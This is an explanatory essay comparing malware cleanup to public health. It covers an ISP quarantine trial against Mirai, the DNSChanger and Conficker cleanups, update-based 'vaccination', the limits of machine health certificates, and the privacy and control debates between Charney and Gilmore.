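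From November 2017 to April 2018, researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The first group was quarantined and could reach only 41 websites, including security tools, Microsoft's updates, webmail and banks. Customers who tried to browse elsewhere saw a warning with instructions. They could release themselves by reporting what they had done, but lost this option after repeated quarantines within 30 days. The second group received the instructions only by email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days.

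| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About seven more of the 40 quarantined customers had their networks cleaned than would be expected at the unnotified group's rate. Because the groups were so small, the true benefit of quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 34 percentage points. Notifying customers by email had no detectable effect.

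Without the unnotified group, the provider could have credited quarantine with the full 92%. Many infections ended by themselves, probably because restarting a device usually removes Mirai. Public health interventions are hard to evaluate for the same reason. Dykstra and Yurcik begin with John Snow, the physician who traced London's 1854 cholera outbreak to a water pump. They write that officials removed the pump's handle and the outbreak ended, but deaths had already been falling.

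Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier stage of the study, only five were infected again in the following five months. This surprised the researchers, because six of the seven vulnerable devices in their laboratory caught Mirai again within an hour of restarting. They found no satisfactory explanation. Customers didn't always understand the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran antivirus software on their PC, which can't remove malware from a camera, though many also disconnected the infected device.

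Quarantine burdened both the customers and the provider. Across the two stages, 22 of 137 quarantined customers said they couldn't work, and almost half called the help desk. Only three of the 40 customers who received emails called. The provider pays for those calls and may lose angry customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Dykstra and Yurcik describe this weak incentive. Noroozian also concludes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works but is costly. The provider never quarantined its business customers.

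These results apply best to malware that noisily attacks other machines and disappears when the device restarts. They provide little evidence about an intruder who has stolen a signing key or altered a machine's firmware.

### Two larger clean-ups

DNSChanger was malware that made computers use criminals' servers to look up website addresses. The FBI estimated that it had infected about 4 million computers. Police arrested the operators in November 2011. Switching off the servers would have cut victims off from most of the internet, so a US court let a non-profit organisation run clean replacements while owners repaired their machines. A public test page showed visitors whether their computer was using the replacement servers, without relying on a report from the computer itself.

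The replacement servers ran until July 2012, four months longer than first planned. Despite months of publicity, about 200,000 to 300,000 computers still depended on them shortly before the shutdown. Keeping infected machines online gave owners time to repair them, but some waited until their connection failed, if they acted at all.

The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows machines, starting in 2008. Defenders took control of the internet addresses it used to receive orders, which largely stopped its operators from using the machines but didn't clean them. Nearly a million were still infected six years later. Çetin and colleagues cite research that found that national clean-up programmes had no clear effect.

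### Vaccination

The closest equivalent to vaccination is an update that removes a weakness before malware can use it. In 2010, Shostack's work at Microsoft led the company to issue an update changing AutoRun, a Windows feature that malware used to spread. Shostack's *Cyber Public Health workstream* uses Microsoft's reports to estimate that the change led to roughly 1 million fewer infections a month. There was no comparison group without the update, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

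Updating some machines can also protect those that haven't been updated. If an infected machine would infect three others when none are immune, it will infect $3(1-p)$ on average when a share $p$ of machines is immune. The outbreak shrinks once this number falls below one, which requires more than two thirds of machines to be immune. Mulligan and Schneider call this protection herd immunity, as in medicine.

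Software makers already distribute updates, but Mulligan and Schneider also want a way to deal with unacceptable harm to people who act for the common good. Several countries compensate people injured by vaccines, but there is no comparable public scheme for a hospital whose computers crash after a security update, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty file.

### Where the analogy fails

A compromised machine helps to produce its own health certificate and may falsely report that it is healthy, whereas a patient usually can't alter a blood sample once the laboratory has it. Even a machine that reports accurately can report only the malware its checking program recognises, an objection Pedro Bustamante of Panda Security made in Dark Reading's *'Collective defense' approach could use certificates of machine health* (2011). Charney replied that the aim was to raise the basic level of hygiene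 and to have a system ready when somebody identified a new threat. That is reasonable for common malware, but a forged certificate defeats the system even when the threat is known.

Diseases evolve, but attackers also study defenders' plans and can deliberately design malware to cause damage when responders take the usual steps. The TanStack worm, for example, could delete an owner's files if responders revoked a stolen token. A successful defence may therefore stop working once attackers understand it.

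Models of person-to-person spread also don't fit a poisoned update. Suppose a million machines use the same update server, and each hour a random 10% of them install the latest version. If a malicious version stays up for two hours, it reaches

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^2 = 19\%$$

of them, or 190,000 machines. None of these machines has to infect another, so herd immunity offers no protection. Owners who update promptly, usually the best-protected group, are the most exposed. A contaminated water supply is a better comparison, and the equivalent of removing Snow's pump handle is to withdraw the release. Some attacks, such as the TanStack worm, combine both patterns.

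Repairs may also have to come through a compromised channel. The DNSChanger malware stopped some computers from getting antivirus and system updates. Route Fifty predicts that criminals would send fake notices saying that a computer had failed its health check, with a link to a malicious "repair".

Quarantine makes this problem harder. The European provider kept Microsoft's update service available to quarantined customers because they might need it. If an attacker controlled that service, leaving it open would let in more malware, and closing it would cut machines off from their usual source of repairs. Owners would then need another source, such as a disc made before the attack.

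### Advantages over medicine

Computers are easier to treat than patients partly because, as Dykstra and Yurcik point out, an owner can investigate a compromised machine, erase it and start it again. They call this reversibility. A technician can also test a repair on a copy of the infected machine first. Technicians can compare an infected machine with an exact healthy copy, which doctors can't do with patients. Many machines run identical software, so a repair that works on one will often work on thousands more.

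Reversibility also makes experiments easier, but they still have ethical limits. Çetin and colleagues left their control group uninformed for only 14 days, to avoid exposing customers to unnecessary risk. Erasing a machine doesn't recover stolen data or make a copied signing key secret again, and it may not remove malware from the firmware.

### Privacy, exclusion and control

The strongest early criticism of Charney's plan came from John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Gilmore on the "computer health certificate" plan* (2010), he expected that Intel and Microsoft would decide which software was acceptable, and that owners of Linux or home-built computers might then lose their internet access. He also objected that medicine uses quarantine only in extreme cases, while Charney would have quarantined every computer until it was proved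 healthy. Gilmore wanted security tools to report to a computer's owner, and suggested that Linux routinely delete manufacturers' attestation keys. Internet providers could not demand attestation if enough computers were unable to provide it.

Charney answered privacy concerns by saying that "examining health is not the same as examining content". In *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy* (2011), he added that contracts and laws should prevent anyone from using the data for other purposes, such as enforcing copyright or building marketing profiles. But his position paper left open how far a certificate should identify the device or its user. A device identifier would help to find the infected machine in a home and to detect when one stolen key is being used to sign for many machines, but it would also make the owner easier to track.

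Charney answered critics who feared exclusion by saying that owners could refuse to show a certificate, though refusing might have consequences. He compared using an insecure computer to smoking in public, arguing that people may risk their own health but not their neighbours'. Owners would have little choice, however, if every bank and employer demanded a certificate. Charney's principles also included government intervention if voluntary measures failed, so Gilmore had some reason to fear compulsion.

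Charney's replies are weakest on control. Limits on the use of data don't determine who decides what counts as a healthy machine, and Microsoft would have benefited from a definition that favoured Windows. Mulligan and Schneider answer this better, because they want public law to govern such decisions and make them transparent and open to challenge. A public body could publish its requirements, accept attestation from several makers and hear appeals from owners whose machines it had rejected.

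The European provider's method avoids much of this dispute. The provider quarantined customers because an outside group had seen their devices behaving as if infected, so it didn't have to inspect their software or ask Microsoft to approve it. A Linux computer that attacked nobody would normally have kept its connection. This method misses infections that outsiders can't observe, but health certificates also miss malware that is unknown or can forge the report.
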